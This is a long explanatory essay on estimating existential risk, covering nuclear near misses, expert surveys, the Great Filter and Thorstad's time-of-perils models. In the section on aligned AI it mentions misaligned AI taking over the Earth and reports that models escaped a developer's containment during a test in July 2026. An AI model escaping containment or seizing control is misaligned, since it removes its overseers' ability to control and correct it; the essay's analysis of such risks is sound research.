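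On 27 October 1962, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, described the incident at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive, a Washington research centre that published his talk, regards it as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo against the Americans. Another officer recalled that the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before he calmed down. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) write in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four submarines on the mission had authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from central command.

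In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

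The fullest collection of such cases is *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues for the London research institute Chatham House. It counts at least 13 since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. Aghlani, in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks governments have probably kept others secret. But a later Chatham House paper (2022) acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss and whether some of the famous cases were close at all. Petrov, for example, had no power to launch anything, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it.

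A count of incidents is of little use for judging the danger without the chance that each would have led to war. If that chance was 0.1% in each of 13 incidents, the total risk from all of them was about 1.3%. At 1% each, it was 12%, and at 10% each, 75%. Nobody knows which of these is nearest the truth. The fact that somebody stopped the escalation every time does not show that the safeguards work, because an incident that nobody stopped would have been a war and would not be on the list.

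The absence of nuclear war so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a steady risk of 5% a year, but it hardly helps to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely in 1945 should now favour 0.1% by only about two to one. Two million years of human survival put an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year on the risk of natural extinction. The same method, applied to 80 years, gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 35 a year for nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war has also varied. It was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in most other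 months, so an average over the whole period is a poor guide to the risk during the next crisis.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem here than it was for the 200,000-year record. Anyone looking back from 2026 must live in a world that survived until then, however dangerous the earlier years were. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this gap in the historical record the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It hides only disasters that would have left nobody to look back. Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors who knew about the war, so the years without one are still evidence about the risk of nuclear war in general, though they are much weaker evidence about the risk of a war that would kill everyone.

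Philosophers disagree about how much humanity's survival shows that the danger was low. If 1,000 worlds existed in 1945, half with a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that kills everyone and half with a 3% chance, then after 80 years people would remain in about 460 of the safer worlds and 44 of the more dangerous ones. Some would say survivors should infer that they probably live in a safer world, because most survivors do. Others reply that there is only one actual world and its inhabitants could not have observed anything except their own survival, so it should not change their minds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a correction closer to this reply, since they ask what observers would see at each level of risk, given that observers exist.

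### Estimates of the total risk

In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30%, or about 7% per century if spread evenly, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Global catastrophic risk*. In his book *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. His estimate of the risk is higher than Leslie's, but it is for the collapse of civilisation, which people could survive and perhaps recover from.

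The first well-known group survey on the danger was an informal one at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that the median participant put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. Participants thought the most likely causes were molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, at 5% each, followed by war of all kinds at 4% and an engineered pandemic at 2%. They gave a natural pandemic 0.05%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The participants were worried or interested enough to attend the conference, and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

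In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the danger over the next hundred years at one in six, which is his personal judgement. He estimates the risk at one in ten from AI that does not share human aims, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in a thousand from nuclear war and about one in ten thousand from all natural risks together. His total already assumes that people will come to take the dangers more seriously. According to the notes in *xrisk questions*, a collection of published estimates, he warns readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, since he intends only to get the order of magnitude right.

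The most careful attempt so far to estimate the danger is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They made predictions, explained them, argued in teams and revised their answers, and could win money for persuading others. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

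These estimates cover different periods and events. Converting each of them into the constant yearly rate that would produce it makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | 30% | 0.07% |
| Rees, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation | To 2100 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |
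| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 17% | 0.18% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.013% |

Even the superforecasters' rate is more than 100 times the limit of 1 in 870,000 on the natural rate. So everyone in the table agrees that people have made the world much more dangerous to themselves, but they disagree about how much more.

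Ord and the 2008 conference are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the conference drew on the same circle of ideas. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quotes its report as saying that about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists treat existential risk as a priority.

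In surveys about AI alone, the estimates depend at least as much on who is asked. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the mean was 50.5%. Several differences may explain the gap. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, AI had advanced a good deal since the earlier survey, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked people to choose a range rather than write a number. It is hard to know how much each difference contributed, but a tenfold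 gap between the medians on nearly the same question is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

### Why the forecasters and the specialists did not converge

The tournament was supposed to bring the two groups closer together, since each had knowledge the other lacked, but their views hardly changed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody will ever check the answer. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

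The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered germs to cause extinction, putting the chances at 0.074% and 0.01% in figures quoted in the discussion of the announcement. Ord, by contrast, considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Part of the difference may be that his figures also cover unrecoverable collapse, and extinction is a more demanding standard. As the 2025 article *Extinction of the human species* points out, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

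Participants who rated one danger high tended to rate the others high too. This suggests that many were expressing a general view of how fragile the world is, as well as what they knew about viruses or missiles. More than half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange possibilities.

How people are asked to answer can also change their estimates. A commenter on the announcement cited a separate survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that this probably affected the tournament less, since most specialists had already thought the question through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible,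 but the employee cited no test of either group.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and specialists had been almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance by then and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The specialists expected faster change in both cases, so their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on hydrogen.

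The Institute found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. Simple rules, such as assuming that the current trend would continue, did better than the individual forecasters, but such rules are little help in predicting an event that has never happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because the answers arrive slowly and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

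The results give one reason to distrust the lowest estimates. If superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, they may also have underestimated its dangers. However, a forecaster who misjudges when AI will win a medal can still be right that it won't kill everyone, and the missing correlation shows that the first error doesn't necessarily imply the second.

### How earlier warnings have fared

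Some prominent warnings were plainly wrong. In 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, by accident, folly or madness. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Both presented their forecasts as near certainties, so events could refute them. A decade without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence against an estimate like Ord's one in six, which leaves a five-in-six chance that none happens.

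The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world, which critics sometimes point out, doesn't show how dangerous the world has been, because nobody could have checked a prediction that came true. Warnings about smaller disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. Many people had warned of a pandemic before 2020. The median participant at the 2008 conference put the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people before 2100 at 60%. If Covid-19 was natural, such a pandemic happened within twelve years.

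Rees made the best-known bet on such a warning. In 2017, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker staked $400 on Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the future. Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

Covid-19 easily met the required number, with about 1.8 million deaths in 2020 alone, but Rees wins only if the pandemic began with a human error, such as a laboratory leak. If the virus passed naturally from animals to people, Pinker wins. The Star's column *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) nevertheless said it was already clear that Rees had won. Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote in The Spectator that Rees would probably have to pay, and that this would be the wrong result.

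About 18 months into the pandemic, UnHerd reported that the deadline for the wager between Rees and Pinker had passed without a settlement. In June 2021, the two discussed whether it was time to choose a winner (*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees 2021). Long Bets does not appear to have named one since. American intelligence agencies still disagreed about the origin of the virus in 2025. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group said the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not supplied.

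The outcome would be weaker evidence about the general danger than the bet's fame suggests. If the yearly chance of such an event were 5%, which would be very worrying, Pinker would still have had about an 80% chance of winning a four-year bet. A win for Rees would show that a laboratory accident can kill millions, which is important for anyone who runs a laboratory. But Covid-19 came nowhere near ending civilisation, and we can't simply use the frequency of disasters on that scale to estimate the frequency of ones a thousand times larger.

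### What the silence of the sky can show

No civilisation's collapse has ever wiped out humanity, so some writers have looked for evidence of the danger in space. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation spreading through space. Hanson thinks that some descendants of any surviving, competitive civilisation would eventually colonise other stars, even if most preferred to stay at home, and would visibly change what they reached. Yet none of the billion trillion or so stars whose past we can see seems to have produced such an expansion.

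Hanson lists the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, including a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular animals, and tool users with large brains. The last step is from humanity's present stage to colonisation. Because we see no sign of such a civilisation, he argues, at least one step must be extremely improbable, and he calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, the lack of visible civilisations is no threat. If all the earlier steps were easy, almost every civilisation at our stage must fail to expand, and humanity should expect to fail too.

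Hanson finds some evidence that hard steps lie in the past. Suppose that life must complete several very unlikely steps by trial and error before its planet becomes uninhabitable. On the few planets where it succeeds, each step takes about the same time on average, however hard it was, because a planet that spent much longer on one would have run out of time for the rest. The fossil record fits this pattern, with about five roughly equal periods between major changes in life on Earth. He admits that other causes, such as the slow build-up of oxygen in the air, may explain some of this timing.

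Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence needs no such explanation. People expect many civilisations because they multiply single best guesses for quantities such as the share of planets where life begins. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown factors that could each be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, which makes an empty galaxy look practically impossible. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make life very rare.

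"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" finds the most uncertainty in how often life begins, where it allows for a range of 200 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for the fact that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, it puts the chance that humanity is alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for that fact raises both figures, with the one for the galaxy rising to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how much one thinks astronomers would have noticed.

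The lack of any sign of alien civilisations barely changes Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of how long civilisations last. Evidence that some factor determining the number of civilisations is low mostly lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor, which is how often life begins. In their calculations, the lack of signs cuts the median estimate of how often life begins by at least a factor of seven and possibly by a factor of 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by no more than half. They conclude that it is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

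A danger ahead would also have to destroy almost every civilisation to explain why astronomers see no sign of others. If life were common and 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still fill the galaxy. AI is a poor explanation for the further reason that machines that killed their makers might spread through space themselves, and astronomers would then see signs of them.

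Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion depends on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. They calculate that it could fail if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Their view is therefore closer to Hanson's than it first appears. Finding fossils on Mars of life that arose independently of life on Earth would make the reassuring explanation for the silence much harder to believe.

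## Whether the danger would end if humanity survived it

If the risk of extinction is high now and stays high, humanity is unlikely to have a vast future. Thorstad (2023) doubts that the risk will fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts that the good of future people counts as much as the good of people alive today, and asks how valuable it would be to make extinction slightly less likely. He concludes that high risk usually weakens the case for protecting humanity's long future, unless the danger is temporary.

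### What a safer century is worth if the danger never ends

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

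This formula gives his figures of about four centuries for a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand for 0.1%.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing any later risk. Their chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which together make v/r. The benefit of the cut is therefore:

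fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out because a higher r means there is more risk to remove but a proportionally shorter future to save. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.02%. Even removing all of it would be worth only one extra century, which is an enormous good but not an astronomical one. Thorstad points out that a cut of one trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

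Things get worse for the pessimist if we compare equal numbers of percentage points, which may seem fairer. Going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, while going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century.

Later centuries might be much more valuable than this one, because more people could live in them and have better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow with time. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

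| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Value might grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. Such growth raises every estimate of the value of reducing risk, but it raises the estimates of people who think the risk is low far more than those of pessimists. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

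The same reasoning affects estimates of cost-effectiveness. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of the threat, the programme would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. But they left out every other risk to humanity. If the total risk is 20% a century, Thorstad calculates, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1% a century, the original estimate hardly changes. When many different catastrophes threaten humanity, preventing one of them achieves less, because another will probably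 kill the people who were saved.

Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's well-known claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that humanity could last a billion years. But for humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, so Bostrom's tiny reduction in total risk would require a huge reduction in the risk in each century. Thorstad acknowledges that reducing risk could still be very valuable if humanity is in a time of perils, since the risk in most centuries would then be low anyway. The journal *Ethics* published a later version of the paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, in 2024.

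### What changes if the danger is short

To model a time of perils, Thorstad assumes that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, r_l, for good. A world that has reached safety is worth:

V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

Cutting the present century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

The first term, before the plus sign, is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it is always less than fv. The second term determines whether the total is astronomical. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, rf, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and by the value of a safe world.

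If r is 20% and f is 10%, the values in present centuries are:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the main term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 9,999, or about 160 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives the later risk as 0.1%, but his formula and table require 0.01%.) With twenty dangerous centuries, the chance of surviving the other nineteen is only about 1.4%, and the value falls to about three centuries.

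*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life would follow, it makes sense to devote a great deal to surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

When the dangerous period is short, though, high risk strengthens the case for reducing it. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N, which is 50% for two dangerous centuries and 20% for five. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries if that risk is 2%, but 160 if it is 20%. Thorstad's warning therefore applies to people who think the danger is high and will stay high for a long time.

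But the risk has to fall 2,000-fold to reach the bottom row of the table, and the usual reason for pessimism suggests that it will not. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and later technologies will probably be more powerful still. In his 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later version, he says only that it is "not well supported". Of the reasons he examines for expecting the risk to fall, he thinks one of the best is that richer societies will pay for more safety. He is less impressed by the hope that people will grow wiser or settle other planets.

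### Growing wiser

Sagan thought that people who kept gaining power without wisdom would surely destroy themselves, which suggests that gaining wisdom would make them safe. Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what it would mean for a civilisation to become wise, why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk so much. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudice receded and people got used to thinking about global risks, but he did not say that this would be enough.

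Ord treats humanity as a single young agent that can acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience and solidarity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Thorstad tests this idea on unity and patience. A country with 5% of the world's people suffers only 5% of the harm from a global disaster. A united world would suffer all of it, so unity would make safety at most twenty times as important to decision-makers. As for patience, some countries have already appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

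The point about patience is strong, but the limit of twenty is less convincing. It measures how much a government would gain from safety, while the pessimist's argument depends on how much safety the government could achieve. Two rival states may both want to stop developing a weapon but continue only because each fears that the other won't stop. A united world would not have this problem, so the risk could fall by much more than a factor of twenty, though nobody has shown how much more.

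Ord thinks humanity will have to work to become wiser. *The Precipice* proposes a three-stage plan for humanity that begins with reaching existential security. People would have to deal with the immediate threats and then build institutions and norms that protect against later ones. Some risk could remain, but it would have to stay low, because defeating today's dangers would achieve little if new ones kept appearing.

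Ord calls the second stage the long reflection. Once humanity was safe, people would take the time they needed to work out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything they could not undo. In the third stage, they would try to bring that future about. Ord puts safety first because moral questions may take a very long time to answer, and humanity has to survive to answer them. He wants reflection to come before action because people could also ruin the future by committing to the wrong values.

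The long reflection depends on existential security and does little to create it. It would also require everyone to hold back, because a group that began to settle the galaxy or redesign human nature while others were still thinking might decide the matter for everyone. Somebody would have to be able to stop such a group. Von Neumann saw the same difficulty in any worldwide ban on technology, and the long reflection might require restraint for centuries. Ord clearly explains what humanity should aim for, but Thorstad asks why anyone should expect humanity to achieve it.

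### Settling space

Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring to stay alive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only real prospect of long-term survival, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting a city on Mars.

The argument works well for disasters that strike each settlement independently. If every settlement has a 10% chance of destruction in a given century, three settlements have a one in a thousand chance of all being destroyed in that century, and ten have a one in ten billion chance. But some disasters can spread between settlements. Suppose that the total risk is 20% a century and that half of it comes from disasters that could reach every settlement. Then the risk can't fall below 10% however many planets people settle, and the expected future grows only from four centuries to nine. For the risk to fall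 to 0.01%, at most 1/2,000 of the original risk could come from disasters that spread.

By Ord's estimates, most of the danger might well spread to other planets with us. Space settlement would help most with natural disasters. It might also help with climate change, but he puts the danger from that at one in a thousand over the next hundred years, and he thinks AI and engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than either. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a machine able to take over the Earth. He also suspects that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a germ could get it to another planet. Ord is not convinced that settling space would end the danger.

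Matthew Rendall replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humans, like other species, seem more likely to survive if they are widely distributed. He thinks war between planets would be difficult and pointless. Misaligned AI could still spread between settlements as information, but some settlements might cut themselves off or live without advanced technology. Humanity would have a long future even if only a few settlements survived.

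Settling other planets is a reasonable safeguard against accidents. If a germ escaped from a laboratory on Earth, people would probably notice before it reached Mars, where settlers would already be living behind airlocks. Settlement is a weaker safeguard against a germ that infects everyone unnoticed before it kills, or an AI that searches for survivors.

The larger problem is that people would take millennia to spread far enough for distance to protect them. If nothing can travel faster than light, people spread over many light years might have years of warning before a disaster reached them. But by the time they had spread that far, the dangerous period would have lasted twenty centuries or more, and the value of cutting today's risk would be somewhere towards the right of the table. Settlements within the solar system could come much sooner but would offer less protection.

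Some writers think space settlement would add to the danger, for instance by leading to wars between worlds. In *Security Among The Stars*, Chris argues that settlement can make humanity much safer "if done right", and that people who worry about existential risk should therefore try to shape it in its early stages.

### Advanced AI and institutions that last

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and the long-term future, replied to Thorstad that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave seven reasons:

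- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will protect them from biological attacks.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter.
- Goods will be made cheaply and locally, so industry will be able to regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters that are confined to one place.
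- Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts as people intend, will block threats from misaligned AI and from much else.
- Advanced technology will make policies stable. For example, AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Most of these would make known disasters smaller or easier to survive. That would help a great deal, but people could still invent new dangers. Only aligned AI and stable policies might stop those new dangers, so most of Shulman's case depends on them.

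Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it happens to reach a condition that lasts. But extinction lasts too, so the two are in a race. Suppose that in each century humanity has a chance s of reaching lasting safety and a chance r of destroying itself. The chance that safety comes first is:

s / (s + r)

If both are 20%, humanity has an even chance. If s is only 1%, the chance is about 5%. Showing that a safe and stable world is possible is therefore not enough, because people also have to reach it quickly. A stable world might also be terrible, since AI police that could enforce a peace treaty forever could also keep a tyranny in power forever.

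Thorstad leaves AI out of his argument. He accepts in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the risks, but he considers the questions too difficult to settle in the same paper. The omission is large because many of his opponents regard AI as both the greatest danger and the most likely way to end the time of perils. He gives good reasons to doubt the other proposed ways of ending it, but he does not test the most popular version of the hypothesis.

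David Bernard examined that version for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. His report lists 18 premises that someone might need in order to show that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because aligned AI will end the danger. Five of them concern whether it really would:

- Aligned AI can deal with all the other existential risks.
- It can also stop anyone from creating a dangerous misaligned AI.
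- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No malicious person or group ever gains control of it.
- No danger that people have failed to foresee destroys them first.

Bernard gives reasons to doubt each of these. Removing a risk almost completely is much harder than reducing it, and wars between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters. AI might even speed up arms races. Developers may have to make a system less capable to keep it safe, which would leave it less able to protect anyone. People might refuse the surveillance that protection required. AI might also not stay aligned indefinitely. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a leading developer could not yet contain its own models during a test.

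If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 0.56% chance of being right. At 50% each, the chance would be about one in 260,000. Bernard warns that these figures are only illustrations, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are connected. For example, an AI that could deal with every other existential risk would probably be good at stopping misaligned AI too.

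Bernard thinks it reasonable to put the probability of the whole case below 1%, but someone could agree with him and still think AI has a fair chance of making the world safe. Many of the 18 premises are about matters other than safety, such as whether animals will have tolerable lives in the future and whether morality requires adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. If the five premises about safety were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, there would be about a 24% chance that all five were true.

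### How likely a time of perils has to be

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that people don't have to think lasting safety is likely. He considers it reasonable to put the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. One of his reasons is that superintelligent AI, if it is possible at all, is a transition risk, so people would not have to face it again every century. A benign AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals might then remove the remaining dangers. When a reader asked why he chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that it was his subjective judgement, but that he was fairly confident 0.5% was too low.

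Small probabilities make a great difference here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 8.1 centuries

That is about 80 times its value if the danger never ends, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance. Even a 1 in 1,600 chance would contribute as much as the simple model does. A critic therefore has to show more than that a time of perils is unlikely.

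Thorstad grants that a one in a million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true would, on many assumptions, give reducing existential risk astronomical value. But he replies that the exact form of the hypothesis matters. The risk might fall for a while and then rise again, since people will invent other dangerous technologies and more reckless leaders will come to power.

Later flare-ups of risk would make surviving the present danger far less valuable. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries but returns to 20% for one century in every ten. The expected value of the "safe" world drops from nearly 10,000 centuries to about 49, and the value of cutting today's risk by a tenth drops from 160 centuries to about 0.8. Rendall's 5% therefore has to be the chance of permanent safety. A few quiet centuries might be much more likely, but they would add little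 to the expected value.

Thorstad also thinks that, without a good argument for it, the hypothesis has less than one chance in a million of being true. It requires a quantity that has recently been rising to drop soon to almost nothing and stay there forever, and few things in nature behave like that. His estimate seems too low, because existential risk was very small for most of human history, and a return to something like that level is not obviously stranger than risk staying at its new level forever. Still, people who expect permanent safety have to explain what would make it permanent.

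He does not claim that these doubts alone refute the case for the long-term future. Someone may believe that the best action for the distant future is 10^15 times as good as the best action for people today. If they think the time of perils hypothesis has a one in 100,000 chance of being true, the ratio falls to 10^10. Doubts about their moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, would reduce it further.

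Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends Ord's model to make it more realistic, partly because a century is too long a unit for changes such as the arrival of advanced AI. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of that work, one participant agrees that the risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras and would like to see a time of perils in which it gradually declines. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, humanity has a chance of never suffering a catastrophe, and only something outside the model, such as the death of the stars, would then limit the value of its future.

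People may also be unsure how dangerous the world is. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. If humanity survives for ten centuries, they should be about 90% confident that they live in the safer world, and the average risk they expect will have fallen from 10% to about 2%. Shulman makes the related point that over long periods the lowest plausible level of risk dominates the average. In this example, the expected length of the future is about 5,000 centuries, even though the risk never changes in either world.

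But if the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of the value of one century, however high the risk is. When the risk is high, the people saved have a short future, and when it is low, the future is long but there is hardly any risk to remove. An effort made now can have astronomical value only if the risk is high today and low later.

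## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

If humanity is in a time of perils, it matters how fast people pass through it. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology as a whole usually makes an existential catastrophe more likely in the end. Many people assume the opposite, because slower progress gives society longer to prepare for each new technology. Whether Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right depends on how much of the danger is state risk and how much is transition risk, and on whether safeguards speed up along with everything else.

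### Less time at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so each level of technology A has its own hazard rate δ(A). Instead of adding up the hazard rate over the years, they add it up over the levels of technology that people pass through. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time people spend there, and moving twice as fast halves that time:

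cumulative risk = the integral over A of δ(A) / (speed of progress at A)

Suppose the next stage of technology carries a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and everything after it is safe. People have about a 90% chance of surviving the stage if they take 100 years to get through it, and about a 95% chance if they take 50.

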